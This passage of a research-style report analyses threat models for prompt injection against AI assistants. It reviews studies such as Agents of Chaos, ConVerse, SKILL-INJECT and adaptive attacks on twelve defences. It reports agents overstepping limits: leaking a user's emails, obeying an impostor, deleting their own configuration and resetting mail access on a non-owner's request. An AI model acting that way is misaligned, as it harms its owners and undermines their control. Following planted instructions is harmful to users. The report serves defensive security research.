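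Other scans give very different numbers. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217 million responses, which contain technical information that web servers send ahead of a page. She found 7,959 sites addressing AI agents in their headers, but only 30 injection attempts. A second scan by her company, Signals Corps, covered files that 113,457 sites publish for language models and found two injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues had counted 7,887 injections in headers, but they treated every header match as genuine without further checks. The studies used different samples and different rules for what counts as an injection, so the lower numbers aren't evidence of a decline.

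Some of the hidden prompts a scan finds have no victim. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes publishing a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, then asking his own assistant about the bins. He was the attacker, the user and the only intended target, but a scan might well count his page as six attacks. Other hidden prompts are plainly criminal. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

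Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted instructions work. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of 5,200 trials. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, and 0.6% for closed commercial models. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

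These results are fairly reassuring about the public web, where most planted text is crude and aimed at any machine that reads it. They are much weaker evidence about a targeted attack on Alice, because someone who wanted her contract would probably email her, and web archives don't include her inbox.

### An attack with no planted instruction

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that began with a request to summarise a web page. By his account, the agent ran hostile code 80% of the time. He tested it in auto mode, in which the software decides which of the agent's actions to allow without asking the user.

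Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, initially presented this as a prompt injection. On 30 August he added a correction, agreeing with a reader on the forum Lobsters that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The harm came from files the agent had fetched, which changed the effect of an otherwise ordinary step. Willison called it "more of a confused environment attack". Press coverage kept to the simpler explanation, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* presents the case as another example of a model with tools following what it reads.

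The name given to an attack affects what a security test covers. Earlier that month, Anthropic had published an outside company's evaluation of indirect prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode. That result and Rehberger's can both be correct if the 720 attempts all relied on planted instructions. A customer would be wrong to conclude from the evaluation that hostile websites could not harm the agent.

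Harm can also start with text written in good faith. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes documentation on more than 100 websites that referred to unowned, potentially dangerous code, which many AI agents installed automatically. The people who wrote the documentation were not attacking anyone, and a filter for malicious instructions would have found none.

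A threat model for Alice's assistant should therefore state which outcomes count as harm and what an outsider can change in the assistant's environment, including the files it may fetch. A threat model that covers only instructions hidden in text leaves out Rehberger's attack.

### When the stranger is a colleague

Suppose the person attacking Alice's assistant is Bob, who works down the corridor. If the attacker were a stranger, the operator could impose a blanket rule that outside email may supply information but may never cause the assistant to open files or write to new addresses. Alice would lose little by it. Some evidence also suggests that strangers find it hard to attack by email. Willison reports that when Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his assistant by email, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all failed. Willison adds that someone with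 a better method could still succeed.

Applying the same rule to Bob would stop Alice's assistant from doing much of its job, because Bob has ordinary reasons to ask for files. How much authority his requests should carry is a separate question. He can also edit documents in shared folders, probably sees some of the assistant's replies, and may use the same product himself and know how it tends to behave.

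The definition of a breach has to change as well. In the bounded problem, a breach was any message to an address that Alice had not named. Bob could do harm without causing such a message, for example by altering the delivery date in the shared contract so that the assistant sends the wrong date to the right supplier. He could also have a confidential file sent to his own address, which Alice may have named for some other purpose. But sending Bob a project file he is entitled to read is not a breach, even if Alice never asked for it. To tell these cases apart, the threat model needs a record of what Bob may see and change, which was unnecessary when the attacker was a stranger with no rights.

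David C cites the rule that a model processing someone's text should keep only that person's privileges. This rule is more practical for Bob than it was for the stranger. While reading Bob's email, the assistant could still search any folder that Bob can open, but it could not fetch him Alice's private files. The rule would not prevent the false delivery date, however, if Bob has permission to edit the contract.

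Bob may also pass on an attack without knowing it. In July 2026 Willison described a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions in a Word document got Microsoft's Copilot to copy them into the next document it helped to write. The new document could then spread them in the same way, without the original. If Bob drafts a report this way and shares it with Alice, an assistant that trusts the report because it came from Bob also trusts text that a stranger wrote and Bob never saw.

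## Whose instructions count when several parties share a conversation

Bob can reasonably ask Alice's assistant for some things and not for others, so a threat model has to state how much weight the assistant should give his requests. Companies that train models rank the parties, with the model's developer first, then the operator, then the user. Text from web pages, files and tools has no authority by default. This ranking works well when one person talks to one assistant, but it gives much less guidance when Alice adds her assistant to a thread with a client and a colleague, or when the assistant negotiates with another company's agent.

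### The instruction hierarchy

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to an operating system, which reserves full control for its core, the kernel, and gives ordinary programs fewer rights. They argued that language models were executing every instruction as if it came from the kernel, so a stranger could use text to reach private data and functions. They proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

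The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because a language model has no built-in equivalent of the code a kernel uses to check rights. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models also give text the authority of whatever role label the surrounding software attaches to it. A wrong label is therefore a security flaw in itself.

In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the order is:

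1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Developer: instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Alice's operator belongs here, despite the name.
4. User: instructions from people such as Alice.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

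Many of the rules are defaults that a user can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. That request overrides the policy against abuse, but no user can override the rule against helping to build a bomb.

OpenAI admits in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully follow it. Research on training models to follow a ranking of instructions also covers fewer levels than the Spec has. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for five levels. It reports that earlier published methods stop at three or four and that none was tested on conflicts between every pair of levels.

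Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, ranks three "principals" in a similar order: Anthropic, operators and users. It defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The model should still consider the interests of people who are not principals. The document calls the order "not a strict hierarchy" because users keep some protections that operators cannot remove.

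Both companies allow delegation. Under OpenAI's rules, a tool result or quoted passage can have authority if a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If Alice tells her assistant to work through a checklist in a shared file, the instructions in the checklist count. She has probably not considered whether a line that Bob adds tomorrow should count too. Anthropic lets operators give users as much trust as operators have, but no more. Operators can also tell the model to believe what users say about their occupation. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should treat those instructions as information and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

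Both documents rank roles, so someone still has to decide who has which role. OpenAI leaves it to the application to label each message with a role, so in a group thread the operator's software decides whose words get which rank, perhaps by accident. If it pastes the whole thread into the user's message as plain text, the client's words get Alice's rank. If it passes the thread to the model as a tool result, even Alice's own words have no rank.

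### Equals, owners and guests

Suppose the software labels both Alice and Bob as users. Alice tells the assistant to hold a draft contract until Monday, and an hour later Bob tells it to send the draft now. Under OpenAI's rule for conflicts between instructions at the same level, the later instruction supersedes the earlier one. This rule makes sense when one user changes her mind, but with two users, it lets whoever writes last decide. The operator could avoid this by stating in the system prompt that Alice is in charge of contracts.

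Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat, email, files and long-term memory. Each agent had one owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

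The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from non-owners, even when the owner had nothing to gain. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. Another refused to give a non-owner the owner's social security number but later handed over whole emails that contained it.

Ownership was easy to fake in some settings. When a non-owner adopted the owner's display name in a channel where the agent had already refused them, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID didn't match the owner's and refused again. In a new private channel, it accepted the display name as proof of ownership, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

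Two other agents received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that someone had stolen the owner's chat account. The claim was false, and both agents were right to refuse to cooperate. But they confirmed their decision by asking the account that the email described as stolen. If the account really had been stolen, the thief would have passed this check and the real owner could not have convinced the agents.

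An agent can know who its owner is and still not know which requests to accept from other people. In one case, someone other than the owner asked two agents to move a file. The agents had the same owner and ran on the same model, but one moved the file and the other refused. They then discussed the request in a shared channel, and one asked the owner which response was right.

A guest can also have a legitimate complaint without any authority. One agent published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them objected and rejected each remedy as inadequate until the agent had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. By Askell and Carlsmith's distinction, the researcher's interest in privacy justified removing the name, but the demand to leave was an instruction that the agent had no reason to obey. The owner overruled that demand as soon as he stepped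 in.

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive. The study shows that such failures happen but does not estimate how often. The agents were early prototypes with very broad permissions, and the researchers did not record every failed attempt. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a request with false markers of authority.

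### "The manager has approved this"

Suppose Bob forwards a travel refund request to Alice's assistant and adds that the head of department has approved it. Bob cannot approve refunds, but the head of department can. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use a similar example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that the presence of an instruction is the wrong thing to look for. The request is ordinary, and what matters is whether the head of department actually approved it.

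An assistant that cannot check whether a payment was approved must risk either wrongful payments or wrongful refusals. If a genuine approval and an invented one leave it with exactly the same evidence, then under any policy it must pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It therefore pays on the invented approval with probability p and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Making the assistant more cautious lowers the rate of wrongful payments and raises the rate of wrongful refusals by the same amount.

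The assistant could resolve this with better evidence, by looking for the approval in the expenses system or asking the head of department. Whether a claim can be checked depends on the records and tools available, so the proof does not show that there will always be claims nobody can check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

Anthropic has a partial rule for such claims. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and nothing confirms it, the model should trust it no more than it trusts the user. The model can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, such as avoiding swearing, because it would accept that request from a user anyway. This reasoning covers mild requests, but requests meant to protect something can also do damage. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret and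 delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its whole mail setup with the non-owner's approval. It lost access to its mail, and the secret remained on the provider's server.

Even when a user has genuinely delegated authority, the limits are rarely spelled out. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested such cases with 300 scenarios in email, coding, project management and finance. In each, the user lets another person ask the agent for a certain kind of action, without listing what the permission excludes. That person then asks for something outside the permission, either as a first request or, in the other condition, after a series of ordinary, permitted ones.

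| Model | Carried out the out-of-scope request, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

History gave the models examples of what the user had meant. It did not simply make them reluctant to act, since they still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests in both conditions. History would also help an attacker who could shape the early requests to widen what seems normal.

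The users in these scenarios never stated the limit, so the researchers had to decide where it was. Few people would dispute their decision for the 129 requests that were destructive, impersonated someone or leaked data. But another 82 asked for a different kind of action with similar risk, and some real users would have been happy for the agent to go ahead. In a separate test, permission for one request was sometimes taken to cover another in the same message.

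### Agents that speak for someone else

When Alice's assistant asks an insurer's agent for a quote on her house, the agent has no authority over the assistant. The assistant must still answer many of the agent's questions, because the insurer needs information about the house to insure it. Ranking the parties by authority doesn't settle which facts the assistant should share or in how much detail.

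*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark in which a user's assistant talks to a service provider's agent to plan a trip, buy a house or arrange insurance. The assistant has access to the user's emails, finances, calendar and medical history. The provider's agent is the attacker, and while doing its normal job it tries to extract private information or get the assistant to do something the user did not want. The benchmark has twelve invented users, 611 privacy attacks and 253 security attacks.

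The researchers sorted the private information into three kinds. The last column gives results for Claude Sonnet 4 in house buying and insurance.

| Information | Example from a house purchase | What the assistant should do | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related and useful | The buyers need two or three bedrooms | Share the need but not the private details behind it | 91–94% |
| Related but private | When they plan to have children | Withhold it | 78–83% |
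| Unrelated | A father's job title and employer | Withhold it | 58–72% |

The assistant leaked most often by giving too much detail about something it had good reason to share. Permission to share housing needs would not have prevented this unless the permission also specified how much detail to give.

Privacy and security attacks both succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against any of the other six models tested. Privacy attacks on it succeeded 88% of the time in travel planning and 85% across all three domains, and security attacks succeeded 60% of the time across the domains. Security attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 11% of the time and privacy attacks 73%. Some low rates partly reflect unfinished work. In travel planning, security attacks on Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded 2% of the time, but the model completed only 64% of the required parts of the plan.

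The attacker in these tests also gave up fairly easily. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, explains that the provider's agent drops an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists.

About 61% of the security attacks were upselling attempts. In one, the provider's agent proposes a house within the buyer's price range but adds management and travel services the buyer never requested. A human salesperson who did this would be pushy, but few people would call it a security breach. Gomaa and colleagues can count it as an attack because they recorded each user's preferences in advance. Without a similar record of what Alice wants, nobody could tell whether an insurer's agent had attacked her assistant or made an ordinary sale.

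Suppose an agent writes to Alice's assistant on behalf of another company's customer and asks to change a delivery address. The customer may well be entitled to change it, but the assistant also needs to know whether the agent represents the customer and whether the customer asked for this change. The assistants in *ConVerse* had no trusted source for checking an outside agent's claims.

### Boundaries inside a multi-agent system

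Messages can lose or gain authority within one product. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among sub-agents. Under Anthropic's rules, it acts as an operator or user towards its sub-agents and treats what they send back as information rather than as instructions. If a user tells a sub-agent halfway through a job that she wants the report in French, and the sub-agent passes this on, the orchestrator receives her request only as information. Conversely, if the orchestrator fails to catch a stranger's instruction and passes it on, the sub-agents receive it from a principal, a party whose instructions they are expected to give weight to. Anthropic says it will probably provide more guidance on settings like these.

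*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes a threat model for multi-agent systems, defining a system as a set of agents, S = {a₁, …, aₙ}. Each agent aᵢ has a role rᵢ, a set of permitted tools Tᵢ, and a trust boundary Bᵢ that specifies which other agents may send it messages. A threat model for a single assistant can draw one boundary between the system and the outside world, but here every agent has its own, so messages between agents need checking too. An attack succeeds if it makes an agent act outside its permitted scope.

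The attacker can write content that at least one agent processes, such as a document, a database record or a user's message, but cannot control the agents themselves. The proposed defences rely on the software that signs messages, enforces tool permissions and monitors traffic, so the threat model excludes attackers who compromise that software.

Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 attempts each, on six agents that analyse financial documents. They used three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among them. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time through tool results, 31% through messages between agents, 28% when aimed at the orchestrator's coordination, and 19% through user input. Attacks could make four of the six agents exceed their scope. Combining four defences cut the overall rate from 31.2% to a reported 4.2%, although the category figures imply about 3.2%.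 Newer models might resist more attacks, and attackers who adapt to the defences might do more damage.

One of the defences attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, along with a record of where its contents came from. On its own, this defence cut successful attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent misled by a stranger's document can still sign its output. The record may show that the document contributed, but the receiving agent still has to decide how to treat the message.

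This threat model has a checkable definition of a breach, because engineers can write down each agent's tools and role. But it defines permission by role, not by the person the agent is serving. An agent allowed to send email stays within its scope when it sends Alice's contract to the wrong client. The threat model also excludes the attacker in *ConVerse*, who runs their own agent, so a system that passed Paul and Nandy's tests could still reveal too much to an insurer.

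### Alice, a client and a colleague

Alice adds her assistant to a thread with Bob and with Dana, who works for a client. She asks it to help Dana with whatever she needs to sign the contract this week. Dana asks for the delivery date. She also asks it to confirm a 10% discount, which she says Bob's manager agreed to by phone. Bob asks it to post the cost sheet for the deal so he can check the figures.

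The assistant can clearly tell Dana the delivery date. Dana has no authority over the assistant, but Alice has asked it to help Dana, who needs the date.

Alice's instruction, read literally, might cover the discount too, but she probably did not mean it to and may not have the authority to grant it. If the phone call took place, Dana is asking for what the manager promised her; otherwise, she may be bluffing or may have misunderstood. Her message would be the same either way, so the assistant should ask the manager before confirming anything.

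Bob is allowed to open the cost sheet, and a ranking that treats him as a user would favour doing what he asks. But Dana, a client, can read the thread, so posting the sheet there would reveal the company's costs to someone outside it. The assistant should send it to Bob privately. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar mistake, in which an agent promised to reply only by email but posted the reply in a public channel.

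Before anyone can call one of these requests an attack, the threat model must specify:

- who each participant is, and what evidence the system accepts for that, such as a permanent account ID;
- what each of them may see, change and ask for;
- who may delegate authority, over what and for how long, and whether the recipient may pass it on;
- which claims the system can check, and what it does about the others;
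- who can read each channel that the assistant writes to;
- which agents and software the system trusts to relay and label messages correctly.

A tester can then count a request as an attack if carrying it out would have a result the requester had no right to bring about. Dana's request for a discount would count if the manager never agreed to it, even if she thought he had. This rule is reasonable for testing a defence, because the company loses the same money whether or not she meant to deceive anyone, but it would be a poor basis for accusing Dana of wrongdoing.

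Alice will not write all this down each time she adds her assistant to a thread, so most of it will depend on the operator's defaults. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that software outside the model should enforce authority, and that the system should refuse to act when the source of an instruction is unclear. Software could already do this for the cost sheet by comparing the file's permissions with the list of people in the thread. It could not check the discount, because the only evidence is a phone call, so the contract would have to wait until the manager replied.

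## What the attacker can write, what it knows and how often it can try

When Dana asks for her discount, the assistant's software can at least identify the account that posted the message. Much of the other text an assistant reads comes with less information about who wrote it. A threat model therefore has to list the channels through which text reaches the model and state who can write to each. It also has to state what the attacker knows about the system and how many attempts they get. The number of attempts matters because a defence that stops 99% of them will probably fail at least once against someone who makes a hundred.

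### Eight channels

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers and sorts an agent's inputs into three levels of trust. It classes the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as "partially trusted". The "partially trusted" label mostly reflects a disagreement among researchers, most of whom treat retrieved documents as safe while some study attacks through them. Alice's operator needs to list more kinds of input than these.

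| Channel | Who can normally write there | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post on their sites | Untrusted |
| Email | Anyone who has Alice's address | Untrusted |
| Retrieved documents | Colleagues, and outsiders whose files a colleague saved | Partly trusted |
| Tool results | The tool's provider, and whoever supplied its data | Untrusted |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Trusted as a guide to using the tool |
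| Skill files | The skill's author, often a stranger | Instructions to follow |
| Memory | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read | Its own notes |
| Other agents' messages | Another agent, drawing on anything it has read | Depends on that agent's role |

Text can move from a less trusted channel to a more trusted one without anybody breaking a rule. Web pages and emails usually arrive as tool results, and some products mark them as foreign. *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of the threat model for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, describes wrapping fetched pages and emails in randomised markers with a security notice. It calls the wrapper "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can erode. The wrapper is also lost if a user copies a paragraph from a web page into their own request, because the text then arrives as part of the user's message.

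A retrieved document can look internal even though an outsider wrote it. For example, a supplier emails a brochure, Bob saves it in a shared folder, and a month later the assistant's search returns it as a company document. Tool results can mislead in a similar way. Alice may have good reason to trust the company that runs her calendar, but outsiders write the titles of the meetings they invite her to.

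Tool descriptions start out relatively trusted, because the model can hardly use a tool without relying on the short text that explains what it does and when to use it. If the tool's developer can revise the description later, the operator's approval covers only the version it read.

Memory can turn a stranger's claim into the assistant's own record. If Alice's assistant summarises a stranger's email in a note on Monday, it rereads the claim on Tuesday without the stranger's name. The companies behind the "summarise with AI" buttons relied on this. Messages between agents can lose the source of a claim in the same way, since one agent's report to another may consist largely of what the first agent found on a web page.

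In most of these cases, software labels text by where it last came from rather than by who wrote it. A more careful system could record who wrote each text and give every summary the trust level of its least trusted source. That rule is sound, but once the assistant has read one outside email, almost everything it writes would count as untrusted, including its reply to Alice.

### The edit set

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, write the input to a system as a pair, x = (t, u). Here t is the trusted part, made up of the user's request and the instructions that apply to it, and u is the untrusted content the system needs for the task. The attacker leaves t alone and replaces u with some u′ from a set C(u):

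x′ = (t, u′), with u′ ∈ C(u), and y′ = f(x′).

The system is f, and y′ is everything it then writes and does. C(u) is the edit set, the list of changes the threat model allows. If B is the set of outcomes that count as a breach of the original task, a security claim means that f(t, u′) falls outside B for every u′ in C(u). Because models behave partly at random, a realistic claim is that the probability of landing in B stays below some small number.

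A security claim is stronger when it covers a larger edit set. If C₁(u) is contained in C₂(u), a system that is secure against every edit in C₂(u) is also secure against every edit in C₁(u), but the reverse may not hold. Two laboratories can therefore report the same success rate for the same assistant but support claims of very different strength, if they tested different edit sets.

In Gong and colleagues' setup, the attacker can only insert text at one chosen place and cannot delete, rewrite or reorder the existing text. This fits someone who can leave a comment on a web page. The assistant still has everything it needs for its task, so a test can fairly require the assistant to complete it.

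**Whole documents.** A stranger who emails Alice writes the entire message. If u is a list of documents (d₁, …, dₙ) and the attacker controls dⱼ, the edit set contains every list made by replacing dⱼ with any text. Bob's false delivery date is an example, because he overwrites the true one. An assistant that ignored all planted instructions would still pass on the false date. The test must also require less of the assistant, since no assistant can find the right date if the only copy of the contract is wrong.

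Some attackers control more than one document. If a filter approves each document separately, that doesn't show the documents are safe when the model reads several together. With retrieval, planting a file can also change which files a search returns. The untrusted content is u = R(q, D), where q is the assistant's search, D is the document store and R is the search engine. It makes more sense for a threat model to limit how many files the attacker can add to D, and then let the search run, than to limit what the attacker can change in the passages the model happened to read.

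**Replies chosen after seeing the query.** The insurer's agent from the previous section writes each reply after seeing the assistant's question, so its i-th reply is a function of all the questions so far, uᵢ′ = g(q₁, …, qᵢ). The edit set now contains strategies such as g as well as fixed texts.

This attacker gains by learning what Alice wants. Write s(t, u′) for the chance that text u′ succeeds when her request is t. An attacker who must commit to a text beforehand can at best choose the one with the highest average success over her possible requests. An attacker who learns the request first can choose the best text each time:

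max over u′ of E[s(t, u′)] ≤ E[max over u′ of s(t, u′)].

E stands for the average over requests. Suppose Alice is equally likely to make any of ten requests, and each request has its own attack text that always succeeds on that request and never on the others. An attacker who must choose the text before seeing the request succeeds 10% of the time, while one who sees the request first succeeds every time. A laboratory that tests an assistant with a fixed set of emails therefore learns little about how safe the assistant is in a live conversation with a hostile agent.

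### Why a distance does not work for text

The pixel bound is an edit set as well, and a useful one because an image inside it keeps its right label.

An equivalent for Alice's assistant would need a distance between texts and a radius within which no change alters the right response. Counting changed characters fails even at a radius of one, because "3 May" and "8 May" differ by one character and Alice asked for the delivery date. A distance based on meaning could place those two dates far apart, but only if it accounted for which details matter for this request. Its designer would already have had to decide what the right response was, which is the judgement the distance is supposed to replace.

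A stranger's email has no original to measure its distance from. A length limit, like the 200 words in the bounded problem from the first section, makes an experiment repeatable, but it limits how much the attacker writes, not what the text can cause. Gong and colleagues measure distance between outcomes instead, and they note that this distance does not show how serious a violation is.

Access is easier to specify. For a deployed assistant, C(u) will look more like a table of permissions than a formula. An engineer can list who may edit a folder, send mail to an address or publish an update to a tool, and check that list against the system's settings.

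### Skill files

The pair (t, u) is valid only if software can tell trusted instructions from untrusted content. Agent skills make this hard. A skill is a folder of written instructions, and often scripts, that an agent uses for a particular job, such as making slides. Users can write their own, but third-party developers write most of them and publish them on marketplaces. The agent's software puts the skill's name, location and a short description into the system prompt. The model opens the full instructions when it decides the skill is relevant.

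Many defences treat instructions in third-party text as suspicious. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that this cannot work for a skill file, which consists entirely of instructions. The system has to find the bad instruction among good ones. It also cannot plan all its actions from the user's request alone, as some stricter designs do, because the user installed the skill to shape those actions.

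Their benchmark has 202 test cases built on 23 skills. In 76 cases, the planted instruction asks for something that no agent should do, such as destroying the user's files. In the other 126, the action is acceptable under some company rules and forbidden under others. The researchers ran these 126 cases with no rule in the system prompt, with a rule that forbids the action, and with a rule that allows it, in which case refusing counts as a failure.

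Schmotz and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own coding agent. With no rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 41.0% of the context-dependent instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash carried out up to 79.0%. The researchers acknowledge that these cases are ambiguous, so it would be unfair to call all of them breaches. Carrying out the plainly harmful instructions is clearly a breach. Haiku 4.5 did so in 8.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 15.9%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 68.3%.

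The benchmark also varies the edit set. In the basic version, the attacker adds text to the body of the skill file. If the attacker could also add a script, success rose from 53.8% to 71.8% on the context-dependent cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% on the harmful ones, in many cases because the model ran the script without reading it. In another version, the attacker also controls one sentence of the description, which the software loads into the system prompt. Averaged over three models, the agents followed the planted instruction at these rates:

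| Rule in the system prompt | Attacker writes in the file only | Attacker also writes one sentence of the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Forbids the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Allows the action | 43.1% | 50.1% |

One sentence in the description almost cancels the benefit of the rule. With that sentence present, agents that had a rule against the action still took it 43.7% of the time, close to the 46.8% for agents that had no rule and faced an attacker who could edit only the file. In the notation above, the attacker is now editing t instead of u. The size of the effect is a little uncertain because the paper's text gives an average increase of 10.6 percentage points, while its table gives 14.1.

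The row for permitted actions is also odd, because with the attacker confined to the file, agents took the action slightly less often when a rule allowed it than when there was no rule. Some agents seem to have reacted more to the mention of a security policy than to its content. Language models that screened the skills beforehand made a similar mistake. They recommended 88% to 99% of clean skills and caught most of the altered ones, but most of the models still rejected altered skills when a policy authorised the action.

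This attack resembles ordinary malware in that Alice chose to install the skill, and installing software from strangers has always been risky. Schmotz and colleagues likewise describe skills as a supply-chain problem and recommend treating them as untrusted code with as few permissions as possible. But unlike a program, which a scanner can compare with known malicious code, a sentence in a skill may be malicious or harmless depending on a company's rules about where its files can go.

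### What the attacker knows

A threat model also has to specify what the attacker can find out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: white-box access, black-box access that includes the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and black-box access to the finished text only. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 9 assume white-box access and 28 assume black-box access.

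These levels describe what the attacker knows about the model but not what it knows about the task. Gong and colleagues call their attacker black-box, although the program that writes its attacks receives the user's request, the relevant documents and an example of a correct answer. Bob may have most of this information, while a stranger writing to Alice has none of it. An operator who assumes that a "black-box" attacker knows as little as the stranger will misjudge what the test measured.

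Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get. Someone attacking a chatbot as a user sees every reply. A stranger who emails Alice may see nothing, or may see a reply that reveals how the assistant understood the message. Wang and colleagues note that agents provide other sources of feedback, such as logs, stored memories and the visible effects of their actions. Bob could learn something just by watching a shared document change. Security proofs must specify exactly what the attacker observes, but many experiments leave this vague.

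The attacker may also know which defence is in place. Security researchers usually assume so, following Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Nasr and colleagues tested how much secrecy would help MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model attempts the same actions again, they probably came from the text it read rather than from the user. Attacks made with full knowledge of MELON succeeded 95% of the time, and attacks that took no account of it still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have helped but would not have made MELON safe.

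### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

That measurement comes from the October 2025 test of twelve defences described at the start of this report. Nasr and colleagues criticise earlier tests that used either fixed lists of old attacks or automated methods with little computing power and no knowledge of the defence. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to beat it and gave that method ample computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how many resources that would take. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

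| Kind of defence | Defences | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Adds wording or markers that keep the model on its task | Above 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
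| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden test that should expose an injection | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76–95% for MELON |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, and MetaSecAlign 2%. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time with limited information about the target. Recruiting people is expensive, but a company that relies on automated tests alone will probably miss attacks.

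The percentages are not comparable, because each defence was tested on the benchmark its designers had used. They are also not estimates of what would happen to Alice. In the automated tests of filters, the attacker received the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending email would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their narrower claim is that a defence should not be called robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. They add that surviving the tests does not prove a defence secure, since the testers may have failed to find the right attack.

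Companies have since worked harder to build strong attackers for their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, cites the study when it warns against relying on fixed sets of attacks. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, for some of its tests. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public contest to attack agents, a joint effort by researchers from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes.

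Testing with better attackers has not fully solved the problem, because a test can also target the wrong outcome. Gong and colleagues got past a version of MetaSecAlign in 36.7% of samples by aiming for plausible errors in the answer, without adapting their attack to MetaSecAlign. A standard set of attacks succeeded in 3.2%.

### How often the attacker can try

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

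1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1%, this comes to about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

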